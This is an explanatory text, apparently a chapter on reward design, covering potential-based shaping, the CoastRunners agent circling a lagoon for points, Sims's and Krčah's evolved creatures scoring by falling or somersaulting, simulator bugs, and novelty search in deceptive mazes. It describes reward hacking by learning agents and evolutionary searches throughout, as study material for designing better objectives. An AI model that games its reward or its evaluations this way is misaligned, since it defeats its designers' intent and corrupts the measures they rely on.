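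With discounting, the sum is γ^*T* Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. Shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), to every policy's total, so their order stays the same. The cancellation depends on using the same γ in the shaping reward as in the agent's total.

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not have this form, and they give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. Even with their guarantee, a potential can be a poor guide. Distance to the goal, for example, can lead a search into a dead end.

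### When the evaluation stops at a fixed time

Most evaluations in a genetic algorithm end after a set number of steps, wherever the candidate is, so the final potential Φ(*s*_T) stays in the score. Candidates that start from the same place have the same Φ(*s*₀), but those that finish closer to the goal get more credit.

This can still favour the wrong candidate. Suppose each rider has five trials. One rider reaches the goal in two of them and ends up back at the start in the other three, so it averages (200 + 200 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 80. Another always finishes 10 metres short and averages 90, so selection favours it even though it never reaches the goal.

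The designer can remove this credit by setting the potential to zero at the end of every evaluation. The table compares the three scoring rules, each with the bonus of 100 for arriving.

| Rider | Positive cosines only | Reduction in distance | Reduction in distance, final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Circles 100 metres away for 1,000 steps | 318 | 0 | 100 |
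| Circles for 900 steps, then rides to the goal | 486 | 200 | 200 |
| Rides to 10 metres from the goal and circles there | 380 | 90 | 100 |

In the last column, a rider that fails to arrive, even one that has only gone in circles, receives an adjustment that brings its shaping total to 100. Riders that arrive also get 100 from shaping, so the candidates' scores differ only by the bonus. The rider that dawdles for 900 steps ties with the direct one, so a designer who cares about speed has to score speed separately.

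Potential-based shaping doesn't help a genetic algorithm that chooses parents by tournament or ranking, because adding 100 to every score leaves the order unchanged. If no candidate reaches the goal, all of them score 100 and the bootstrap problem remains. A reinforcement learning agent still benefits, because it learns from the reward at each step before it knows the total. For some learning methods, the shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with the potentials as its first estimates of how good each state is. A genetic algorithm that uses only the total has no such estimates to improve.

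A shaping reward therefore cannot guide this kind of selection without changing how the candidates rank. Any guidance has to come from the credit for the final position, which is an ordinary proxy. It is much safer than the positive cosines, because circling cannot increase it and it can never exceed 100 here. The designer can also outweigh it with a bonus for reaching the goal. In the five-trial example, a bonus above 400 would put a rider that arrives once, and otherwise ends up at the start, ahead of any rider that always stops short.

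A rider that reaches the goal from 200 metres away earns 200 for the reduction in distance, twice as much as one that reaches it from 100 metres away. If each candidate starts at its own random position, selection will partly favour those that happened to start farther away. Giving all candidates the same set of starting positions avoids this.

### Other safe rewards

The converse of the theorem applies when the designer knows nothing about the system. In a particular task, other additions to the reward may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in each task.

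A simple way to repair the bicycle's reward without a potential is to keep the reward for positive cosines but subtract 0.6 at every step. Lingering earns at most 0.5 per step on average, so every delay now loses points. The direct ride earns 100 − 60 + 100 = 140, while 1,000 steps of circling earn 318 − 600 = −282. However, the designer has to know the 0.5 limit to choose the penalty. A candidate that can't yet find the goal may also score better by falling over early than by riding around, unless a fall loses even more points.

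*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) trains simulated cars with a heading reward that is nearly the reverse of the bicycle's first one. The reward depends on the angle between the car and the road. A car loses up to 1 point per step for pointing the wrong way and gains at most 0.0025 for pointing along the road, and both amounts are multiplied by a randomly drawn weight. A car that kept turning in full circles would lose an average of 0.318 times the weight per step. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points. Even at the largest weight, a car would have to point along the road for 4,000 steps to gain that much from the heading reward, so the heading reward mostly discourages errors, while the waypoint reward encourages the car to move forward.

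Researchers still build rewards for bicycles by hand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a controller in simulation and transfer it to a real bicycle, using a reward that combines behavioural terms for balance, speed and steering. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a mixture unless the extra terms have the potential form.

The original guarantee also covers only one agent. When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the guarantee to games with several players, showing that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. If a game has several equilibria, this result doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

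### A boat race that never finishes

A better-known loop, also from reinforcement learning, occurred in the computer game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, reports that the company had assumed the score would reflect success in the race and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

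The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI reports that completing the course normally could not earn as much.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score, which OpenAI used as a proxy for winning the race. Either way, the reward had the same fault as the bicycle's. The boat gained points by returning to the same place, and it could do so again and again.

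If the reward were for the change in the boat's position along the course, a lap of the lagoon would earn no net reward. The number of targets hit so far could also be treated as a potential, since each hit raises it by one. But the count is higher after a lap, so the boat is not back in the same state and the rewards don't cancel. Setting the final potential to zero would fix this by taking back all the target points at the end of the race. Without this condition on the final state, a designer could describe any running score as a potential.

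OpenAI proposed three other remedies, without testing them on the game. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish. People could judge its runs, and OpenAI thought that very little of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer a sensible reward from many similar games, in which finishing usually matters. OpenAI pointed out that this last method could also fail, because an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor matter where the stakes were much higher.

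*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when it is safe to improve a proxy. It calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected score on one can never lower the expected score on the other. When policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank all policies in the same order, as with potential-based shaping. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. A genetic algorithm's population is finite, but crossover and mutation keep adding candidates, so a proxy that ranks one generation correctly may rank the next one incorrectly.

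## Virtual creatures scored on speed and height

The boats and the bicycle had fixed bodies, so the search could change only how they steered. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, let a genetic algorithm design the body as well. He worked in computer graphics, where it is hard to make an invented creature move convincingly without planning every movement by hand. His creatures were made of blocks and evolved to swim, walk, jump, follow a light or compete for a green cube. Being able to change the body gives a search many more ways to raise the score, some of which require hardly any movement.

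### Growing a body and a controller together

The genome of a Sims creature is a set of growth instructions. Each instruction gives the size of one rigid block, the type of joint that attaches it to the previous block, and how far that joint can bend. Links between the instructions specify where to attach the next block and at what angle. A link can lead back to the same instruction, so one instruction can produce a chain of blocks. Two links to one instruction can produce a matching pair of legs.

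Each instruction also contains a small neural network, so every copy of a limb has its own copy of the controller. The networks receive joint angles, ground contacts and, for some tasks, the direction of a light, and they output forces at the joints. The maximum force at a joint is proportional to the cross-section of the blocks it connects, as with real muscles. A creature that doubles in every dimension therefore becomes four times as strong but eight times as heavy, which makes walking harder but doesn't stop it from falling over.

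The population usually had 300 creatures. Sims kept the best fifth and gave each survivor offspring in proportion to its score, which combined truncation selection with proportionate selection.

### A high score for falling over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved results that surprised the researchers who ran the experiments. One contributor, Sims, had scored his land creatures on their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

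A simple calculation shows why height paid so well. Suppose a rigid pole of height *h* topples over without its foot slipping. Its centre of mass starts *h*/2 above the foot and ends up *h*/2 to the side, so its average ground velocity over a trial of *T* seconds is

*h* / (2*T*)

A 10-metre pole that falls over scores 0.5 metres per second in a ten-second trial, while a creature that crawls steadily at 0.3 metres per second scores 0.3. Moving the pole's weight to the top would nearly double its score. Almost any mutation that makes the pole taller raises its score, whereas a crawler needs several joints to move in the right order before it can move forward.

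Longer trials make falling over a worse strategy, whereas they made circling a better one for the bicycle. Circling earned a little reward at every step, so it outscored the direct ride only in long trials. A creature that falls over gains distance only once, so its average speed drops as the trial gets longer. The pole beats the crawler in any trial shorter than about 17 seconds, but over a minute it averages only 0.08 metres per second.

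Sims kept the ten-second trial and the scoring formula but changed the starting conditions. Before scoring began, the program ran the simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. Joints folded and legs slid apart, so most tall bodies would have collapsed before their movement counted.

This repair could still fail in principle. A tall block with a flat base can stay upright without muscles or friction, so a creature built around one could push itself over once scoring began. Such creatures do not seem to have become dominant. The walkers that Sims published crawled, hopped, rocked back and forth or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

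Sims scored swimming creatures on their greatest distance from the starting point, to favour swimming straight over circling. He gave more weight to speed late in the trial, to favour steady swimming over a single push at the start. This weighting would also have reduced the reward for falling over.

Ignoring the start of a trial can also have odd effects. In another account collected by Lehman and colleagues, Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait was possible if no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the condition because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait. Cully and colleagues wanted a wide variety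 of gaits for damaged robots, so they found this result useful and not an exploit.

### Two ways to score a jump

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) extended Sims's approach with a new genetic algorithm and tested it on walking, jumping, swimming and following a light. The goal of the jumping task was to leap as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues describe two fitness functions that Krčah tried for this task.

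He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the trial. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally the search produced a tall tower that stood still. A jumper whose centre of gravity is halfway up its body raises it to about 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 centimetres. An evenly built tower 30 centimetres tall has its centre of gravity at 15 centimetres, so it scores higher without jumping, and taller towers score higher still.

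Krčah then scored each creature on the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start of the trial. A tower that stands still gets almost nothing under this rule. But some of the new creatures were also extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher than before. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, and the foot swung up into the air as the body fell head first and turned over.

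Both formulas measured a height correctly. A jump raises the centre of gravity and the feet and opens a gap beneath the whole body, but other movements can do one of these without the rest. Krčah's repair stopped rewarding creatures for being tall at the start, but it relied on the block nearest the ground at the start staying the lowest. The somersault swung that block, the foot, above other parts of the body, and the foot swung farther on a taller body.

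The table compares these two rules with three others, using four imaginary creatures. The jumper is 15 centimetres tall and leaps 7 centimetres. The tower and the somersaulting pole are each 70 centimetres tall. The pole's centre of gravity is 60 centimetres up, and it makes exactly half a turn before its head lands. The last creature starts folded flat and stands up to a height of 70 centimetres, keeping its lowest block on the ground. All scores are in centimetres and ignore the thickness of the blocks.

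| What earns the score | Jumper | Tower | Somersaulting pole | Creature that stands up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | 14.5 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Greatest height of the block that was lowest at the start | 7 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at that moment | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Rise in the centre of gravity from the start | 7 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
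| Rise in the centre of gravity after leaving the ground | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sims scored his jumpers on the maximum height of their lowest part, which is probably the rule in the third row. The pole can still score under this rule by pulling its foot up faster than its body falls, even though a creature earns nothing until its whole body is off the ground. Halfway through the turn, the pole is horizontal and every part of it is about 47 centimetres up, although its centre of gravity has been falling the whole time.

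Subtracting the starting height of the centre of gravity deals with both of Krčah's exploits, but it rewards a creature for standing up. The rule in the last row ranks all four creatures correctly. But if the simulated ground were springy enough, a tall body would earn points under that rule by falling and bouncing back up. A settling period before the trial would remove many of these bodies, so the starting conditions matter as much as the formula.

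An exploit like the somersault can also distort a comparison between algorithms. Krčah compared his algorithm with a standard one by counting the evaluations each needed to reach a set score, and reported that his was about twice as fast. He ran each configuration 30 times and counted a run as a failure if it didn't reach the score within 30,000 evaluations. There is no sign that somersaults affected this comparison. But if a creature had reached the score by somersaulting, the run would have counted as a success, and an algorithm that found the exploit sooner would have looked better at evolving jumpers.

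### Movement that exists only in the simulator

A real pole also moves sideways when it falls, and a real somersault also lifts the foot. The simulators computed these movements correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. In other cases the measure was reasonable, and errors in the simulator let creatures move in physically impossible ways.

Some of Sims's early swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short time steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant within each step. The resulting errors can add energy. A weight bouncing on a spring is the standard example. If it would naturally swing with angular frequency ω and the time step is Δ*t*, then Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

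1 + (ωΔ*t*)²

when the energy should stay the same. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings ten times per second gains about 39%. A twitching limb is not an ideal spring, but the example shows why rapid movements profited most from the error. Drag from the simulated water could absorb a small gain much more easily than a large one.

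Sims's published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. His jumpers also exploited a fault in how the simulator handled collisions. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, this fault threw it into the air. None of the five rules in the table would have caught this, because the creature did rise off the ground in the simulation.

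Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. With such long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out again. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

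A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of one thousandth of a second, and up to 1 centimetre in a step ten times as long. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can return a hundred times as much. Cheney and colleagues adjusted how the simulator calculated the time step, increased the damping on contact with the ground and raised the minimum size of a robot. Raising the minimum size also kept candidates out of the size range where the simulator was least accurate.

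A designer can often tell the two kinds of fault apart by rerunning the winner with a much shorter time step. The twitching swimmer and the vibrating robot should lose most of their speed, while the falling tower should score about the same. Building the creature would be a more thorough test, since a physical tower would still fall over but a physical version of the vibrating robot would probably stay where it was. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*.

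A shorter time step does not reveal every simulator fault. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked with so much force that the value for the force became too large for the computer to store and wrapped round to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

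Fixing one gap in a simulator can expose another, much as Krčah's repair of his formula did. Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model to compute the energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next run found low energies by violating a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

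The problem persisted when people used ready-made simulators to repeat Sims's work. Taylor and Massey (2001) rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs with an off-the-shelf physics engine, and part of their paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, describes the deficiencies of such engines and the pitfalls of using them.

### How much weight the stories can bear

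Lehman and colleagues put out an open call on mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Those who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so Sims, Krčah and Cheney are co-authors of the paper that describes their experiments. This makes the collection good evidence that these failures happened as described.

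The evidence is strongest for Sims, because he described the problem at the time. In 1994 he explained why land creatures needed a settling period, and warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy. His *Evolved Virtual Creatures* page also points to a video of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways. The account of Krčah's towers and somersaults appeared ten years after his experiments, and he does not mention either in the slides from his 2008 talk.

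The collection can't show how often such failures occur. Nobody knows how many experiments the people on those mailing lists had run, and researchers with a surprising result had more reason to reply than those whose creatures learned to walk as expected. The editors then picked the best stories. Only 11 of the 27 headed entries concern misleading scores or faults in software and hardware, including one on programs scored by tests. The other 16 describe valid solutions that exceeded expectations or results that resembled something in biology. Lehman and colleagues, who have long experience in the field, say that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably its most common surprise, but they did not count cases.

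Published experiments probably err in the other direction if, as Nelson and colleagues suspected, most failed attempts are never published. Lehman and colleagues explain why even papers about successful projects can leave out exploits. Researchers usually report the final experiments as if they had run no others. An exploit they fixed along the way often has nothing to do with their research question, and many researchers consider their own surprise too subjective for a scientific paper.

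To estimate the rate, researchers would have to watch the best candidate from every run, including the early ones, and count the exploits. They would also need many runs. Krčah used 30 for each configuration, and if one run in 20 ended in an exploit, a set of that size would still have about a 21% chance of containing none.

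## A maze in which getting closer leads to a dead end

Krčah's first score for jumping could rank a tower that stood still above a good jumper. Even a fitness function that ranks every finished solution correctly can keep the search from finding one. Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze and is scored on how close to the exit it stops. A robot that reaches the exit gets the best possible score, as it should. But if the robots that get close early in the run have all entered a dead end, selection fills the population with their descendants.

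This problem is called deception, and it needs a different fix from an exploit. The designer of the bicycle's reward could make riding directly to the goal score higher than endless circling by raising the bonus for arrival. In a deceptive maze, a larger bonus has no effect until a candidate reaches the goal. Candidates on the right route score lower than those in the dead end, so they tend to die out before they can improve.

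The word "deceptive" once had a narrower meaning. In 1987 David Goldberg called a problem deceptive if short pieces of genome that do well separately don't combine into the best whole genome. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, apply the word to any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time by following the score. By that definition, a designer can't be sure that a problem is deceptive until a search has failed on it, and even then the algorithm's settings may be partly responsible for the failure.

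### A dead end on a grid

A small maze shows how wrong the order can be. One corridor runs 3 units north from the start and ends at a wall. The exit is 2 units north of that wall. A second corridor reaches the exit by going 6 units east, 5 north and 6 west.

| Where the robot stops | Straight-line distance to the exit | Distance by path |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 17 |
| In the dead end | 2 | 20 |
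| 5 units along the detour | 7.1 | 12 |
| First corner of the detour | 7.8 | 11 |
| Second corner of the detour | 6 | 6 |
| 12 units along the detour | 5 | 5 |
| At the exit | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the dead end still has 20 units to travel, while the one 5 units along the detour has only 12. But a score based on straight-line distance ranks the first robot far higher, so it wins every tournament between the two. A robot on the detour must cover 12 of the 17 units to tie with a robot that never moved, and more than 15 to beat the one in the dead end. Unless a lucky mutation produces a controller for nearly the whole detour at once, selection works against every intermediate step.

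### Two mazes and three ways to choose parents

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this situation in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) by evolving neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more indicated the goal's rough direction, even through walls. The network's two outputs turned the robot and moved it forwards or backwards. Each trial lasted 400 time steps, which left little time for detours, and a robot that finished within 5 units of the goal counted as a solution.

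The medium map had dead ends that led close to the goal, and a robot could get past them by weaving part of the way along a harder route. On the hard map, the search had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal.

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. Each run had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations. They compared three ways of choosing parents and kept everything else the same. The first used a fitness function of 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal, which rewards final position, as the remaining credit in the bicycle example did. The second, *novelty search*, rewarded robots for stopping where few others had stopped. The third gave every robot a random score.

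| How parents were chosen | Medium map: successful runs | Average evaluations | Hard map: successful runs | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not reported |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (successful runs) |
| At random | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 | not reported |

On the hard map, the distance score was no better than picking parents at random. The difference between three and four successes is not meaningful, but the gap between either of them and 39 is far too large to be chance. The number of evaluations on the medium map varied widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, but the threefold difference is still statistically significant. Novelty search also found smaller networks on that map, averaging about 25 connections against 67.

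The 2011 paper repeats these figures and adds new tests, so it isn't a separate confirmation of the main result. Lehman and Stanley report an independent repetition from 2009, in which Mouret used the same maze with a different algorithm and novelty alone again found solutions fastest. But Lehman and Stanley drew both maps to be deceptive, so the experiments show how badly a distance score can fail, not how often designers meet such a maze in practice.

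### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the fitness function and leaves the rest of the genetic algorithm alone:

1. The designer decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. In the maze, the description is the position where the robot stops.
2. The program runs a trial and records the behaviour.
3. It compares this behaviour with those of the current population and of an *archive* of earlier candidates, and finds the *k* most similar ones. Lehman and Stanley used *k* = 15.
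4. The average distance to these neighbours is the candidate's novelty score, and the program chooses parents by this score.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive permanently.
6. The program checks whether the candidate has reached the goal, and stops the run if it has.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour *x* with nearest neighbours μ₁ to μ_k is

ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μ_k)] / *k*

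In the grid maze with *k* = 2, suppose that two robots have stayed at the start. The first robot to enter the dead end stops 3 units from both of them and scores 3. Once two robots have stopped there, a third scores 0. A robot that gets 5 units along the detour is 5 units from both robots at the start and 5.8 from those in the dead end. Its two nearest neighbours are the robots at the start, so it scores 5. Selection therefore rewards the first one or two robots that enter the dead end, then favours robots that go elsewhere.

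The threshold for entering the archive started at 3.0 and fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry. If more than four candidates entered within 2,500 evaluations, it rose by 20%. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

Lehman and Stanley say the archive keeps the search from going back over old ground. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, doubt that this is the whole explanation. They argue that the archive can make it easier to return to earlier areas, which is often useful. In their simple examples, the archive mainly corrects a bias. Equal changes to a genome don't produce equal changes in behaviour, so a search without an archive samples some behaviours far more than others. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* analyses a simplified version of novelty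 search and finds that the archive's members spread out to cover the space of behaviours while staying efficiently packed. The archive doesn't need to be large, at least in this maze. When Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard map in all 40 runs.

Novelty is also a proxy, which Lehman and Stanley say stands in for "stepping stones", the intermediate behaviours from which a search can reach the goal. They can't recognise the right ones in advance, so they reward anything new and expect some of it to be useful. They argue that this takes much less computation than trying every possible controller, because many controllers end up in the same place and novelty search doesn't reward exploring more than a few of them.

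They also tested novelty search on walking. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point, and its trial ended if it fell. Scoring distance favours a robot that falls a long way forward, much like Sims's falling towers, over one that has begun to swing its legs but topples at once. Over 50 runs, the best walkers averaged 2.88 metres with the distance score and 4.04 metres with novelty search. The longest walks were 6.8 and 13.7 metres, respectively. More than 40% of the distance-score runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

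### The designer still chooses what counts as different

With novelty search, the designer no longer has to guess what progress looks like, but still has to guess which differences in behaviour matter. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects more generally that exploration, diversity and the final reward all depend on what the practitioner believed when choosing the behaviour measure. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to fit the task, and Stanley's later paper, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), calls choosing the measure the most challenging part of the method.

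Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of behaviour description matters on the hard map. They first recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per trial, so that each behaviour became a list of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently and about as fast. They then made the description coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each, and only four of these 960 runs needed more than 500,000 evaluations. The slowest was the four-by-four grid, which distinguishes 16 behaviours and took 117,107 evaluations on average.

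Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the goal. Rewarding unusual distances solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Distance alone can fail to distinguish a robot that has made progress from one that hasn't. In the grid maze, a robot that has covered 12 units of the detour and nearly arrived is 5 units from the exit in a straight line, but so is a robot that never left the start, so the first gets no credit for being different. Even so, rewarding unusual distances succeeded in clearly more runs than rewarding short distances, which succeeded in three.

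These results suggest that the level of detail in the behaviour measure isn't critical, but they are weaker evidence on whether the measure must relate to the goal. Every version used the robot's position, or something computed from it, and the goal was a position. Lehman and Stanley didn't try a measure that has little to do with the goal, such as the robot's average speed. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) write that the designer needs to know which features of behaviour matter for the task, but not how each one affects the score or in which order evolution should acquire them. A designer who breaks the task into staged objectives also needs to know the order.

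### Too much room to be different

The walls of an enclosed maze limit the easy ways a robot can behave differently from the others. To test novelty search without that limit, Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard map so that robots could drive off into the empty space around it. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could score well by leaving in a slightly different direction from the others, without getting better at avoiding walls. Search using the distance score did no better, with 2 successes in 100 runs.

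This seems to conflict with the result for 400 numbers, which describe a far larger set of possible behaviours. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to NEAT starting with small networks. Most behaviours that 400 numbers can describe are erratic paths that only a large network could produce, so the search finds the simple ones first. Outside the maze, though, the useless behaviours are the simple ones. On this account, the number of possible behaviours matters less than how easily a candidate can be new without learning anything useful. They didn't check this directly by repeating the test with an algorithm that starts with large networks.

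Gomes and colleagues encountered the same problem with groups of simulated robots that had to take turns at a charging station. Some behaviour measures allowed so many different behaviours that novelty search became less effective, and combining novelty with fitness helped. In one of their methods, a candidate receives a novelty score only if its fitness exceeds a minimum that rises during the run. In another, the score is a weighted sum of novelty and fitness.

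Requiring a minimum score can mislead the search again if the score still measures closeness to the exit. In the grid maze, every successful route passes a corner 7.8 units from the exit, while a robot that stays at the start is only 5 units away. Any minimum strict enough to remove the idle robots would also remove those at the corner.

### No reason to stay

Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019) object in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* that novelty gives candidates no incentive to reach the goal and stay there. With *k* = 15, once 15 robots have stopped exactly at the exit, the next robot to stop there has a novelty of zero. Selection then favours a robot that stops in an unexplored corner.

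Novelty search can't exploit the rewards it comes across. This did no harm in Lehman and Stanley's maze, because the program ended the run at the first success, but it matters when the designer wants a better solution than the first one found, such as a faster route or a robot that arrives from any starting position. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) gives this limitation as a reason to combine novelty search with a search for reward. Lehman and Stanley had already suggested using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary fitness function to refine it. Mouret's experiments support this approach, since novelty alone solved the maze soonest but novelty combined with fitness produced more exact solutions.

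### Evolving the fitness function as well

Sipper and colleagues proposed to let the search find its own mixture. Their program, SAFE, keeps two populations. One contains 200 robot controllers, each a list of 16 weights that turn sensor readings into movements. The other contains 200 fitness functions, each a pair of numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. A fitness function scores a controller as

*a* / (distance to the goal) + *b* × (novelty)

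Every fitness function scores every controller, and each controller keeps its highest score. Sipper and colleagues also had to select among the fitness functions. They first rewarded those whose scores agreed with the controllers' distances from the goal, but the robots got stuck in the same dead ends as before. In the version that worked, they selected fitness functions only for having unusual values of *a* and *b*.

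They tested four methods on two mazes, with 500 runs of each method per maze, and later added a fixed mixture as a check.

| Method | Successful runs, first maze | Successful runs, second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Fixed mixture, *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 307 | 17 |

The distance score again did no better than chance, even though the robots, the algorithm and the mazes all differed from Lehman and Stanley's. This is good evidence that the score fails on deceptive mazes. The evidence for evolving the fitness function is much weaker, because SAFE's lead over novelty search is small enough to be luck on both mazes, and the fixed mixture did about as well as SAFE.

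This is probably because novelty dominates the sum, which makes SAFE close to plain novelty search. The program stops when a robot gets within 2 cells of the goal, so for all other robots the first term is at most 1/3. Novelty is an average distance in cells, and a typical value would be about 4 if the 1,200 endpoints in the population and a full archive were spread evenly over the 100-by-100 maze. Because the two terms differ so much in size, similar weights don't give them similar influence, although Sipper and colleagues read the average weights in the fitness functions behind successful runs, about 0.84 for *a* and 0.99 for *b*, as a fairly even balance between the goal and novelty. To show an advantage, SAFE would need a task where no obvious fixed mixture of the two works.

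### Measuring the path instead of the straight line

A designer who has a map can fix this more directly by scoring each robot on the distance it still has to travel. In the grid maze, this score puts the robots in the right order, with 12 units left for the one on the detour, 17 for the one at the start and 20 for the one in the dead end. Every step along the detour then improves the score.

In *Investigating an A-star Algorithm-based Fitness Function for Mobile Robot Evolution*, Prabhu, Kyberd and Wetherall tried a more elaborate version of this idea. They evolved the bodies and controllers of robots that had to travel from the centre of a 4-metre arena to a given point. One fitness function used only the final straight-line distance. The other used A-star, a standard route-planning algorithm, to find a route around the obstacles. It then deducted points for the gap at each moment between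 the robot and an imaginary robot following that route at the same speed. It also gave 50 points for arriving, and smaller rewards for arriving quickly, finishing near the goal and not standing still.

| Goal | Success with straight-line distance | Success with the planned route |
|---|---|---|
| C, no obstacles | 100% | 100% |
| A, with obstacles | 100% | 90% |
| B, behind an obstacle | 50% | 0% |

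Each percentage comes from ten runs. For goal B, half the runs with the straight-line score ended with robots pressed against the obstacle, close to the goal but unable to reach it, as one would expect in a deceptive task. Scoring by the planned route did even worse. Prabhu and colleagues let that search continue for about 37,000 generations, while the successful runs with the straight-line score needed between 500 and about 8,000.

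They think the score tied the robots too closely to one ideal route, so the robots tried to follow it and failed to reach either the route or the goal. Nelson and colleagues would call the comparison with the imaginary robot a behavioural term. A robot that goes round the other side of the obstacle loses points even if it is about to reach the goal. Another possible cause is that the robots hardly ever made large turns late in a trial and did not use their obstacle sensors properly.

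Prabhu and colleagues call their results inconclusive and suggest planning a new route from the robot's current position. That would come much closer to measuring the distance left to travel, a measure their experiment did not test by itself. They also had to limit each robot to 15 parts. Without a limit, the search produced long robots that reached the goal with hardly any movement, which a correct path length would not have prevented.

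A path-based score also requires a map and a goal that is a physical location. It can't be used to teach a robot to walk, for example, because nobody can map the shortest route from falling to walking. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) includes a test that isolates the effect of knowing the route, using two versions of a deceptive maze that differ only in the reward. In the second version, the designers placed rewarded points along the way to the target, which the robot can't detect.

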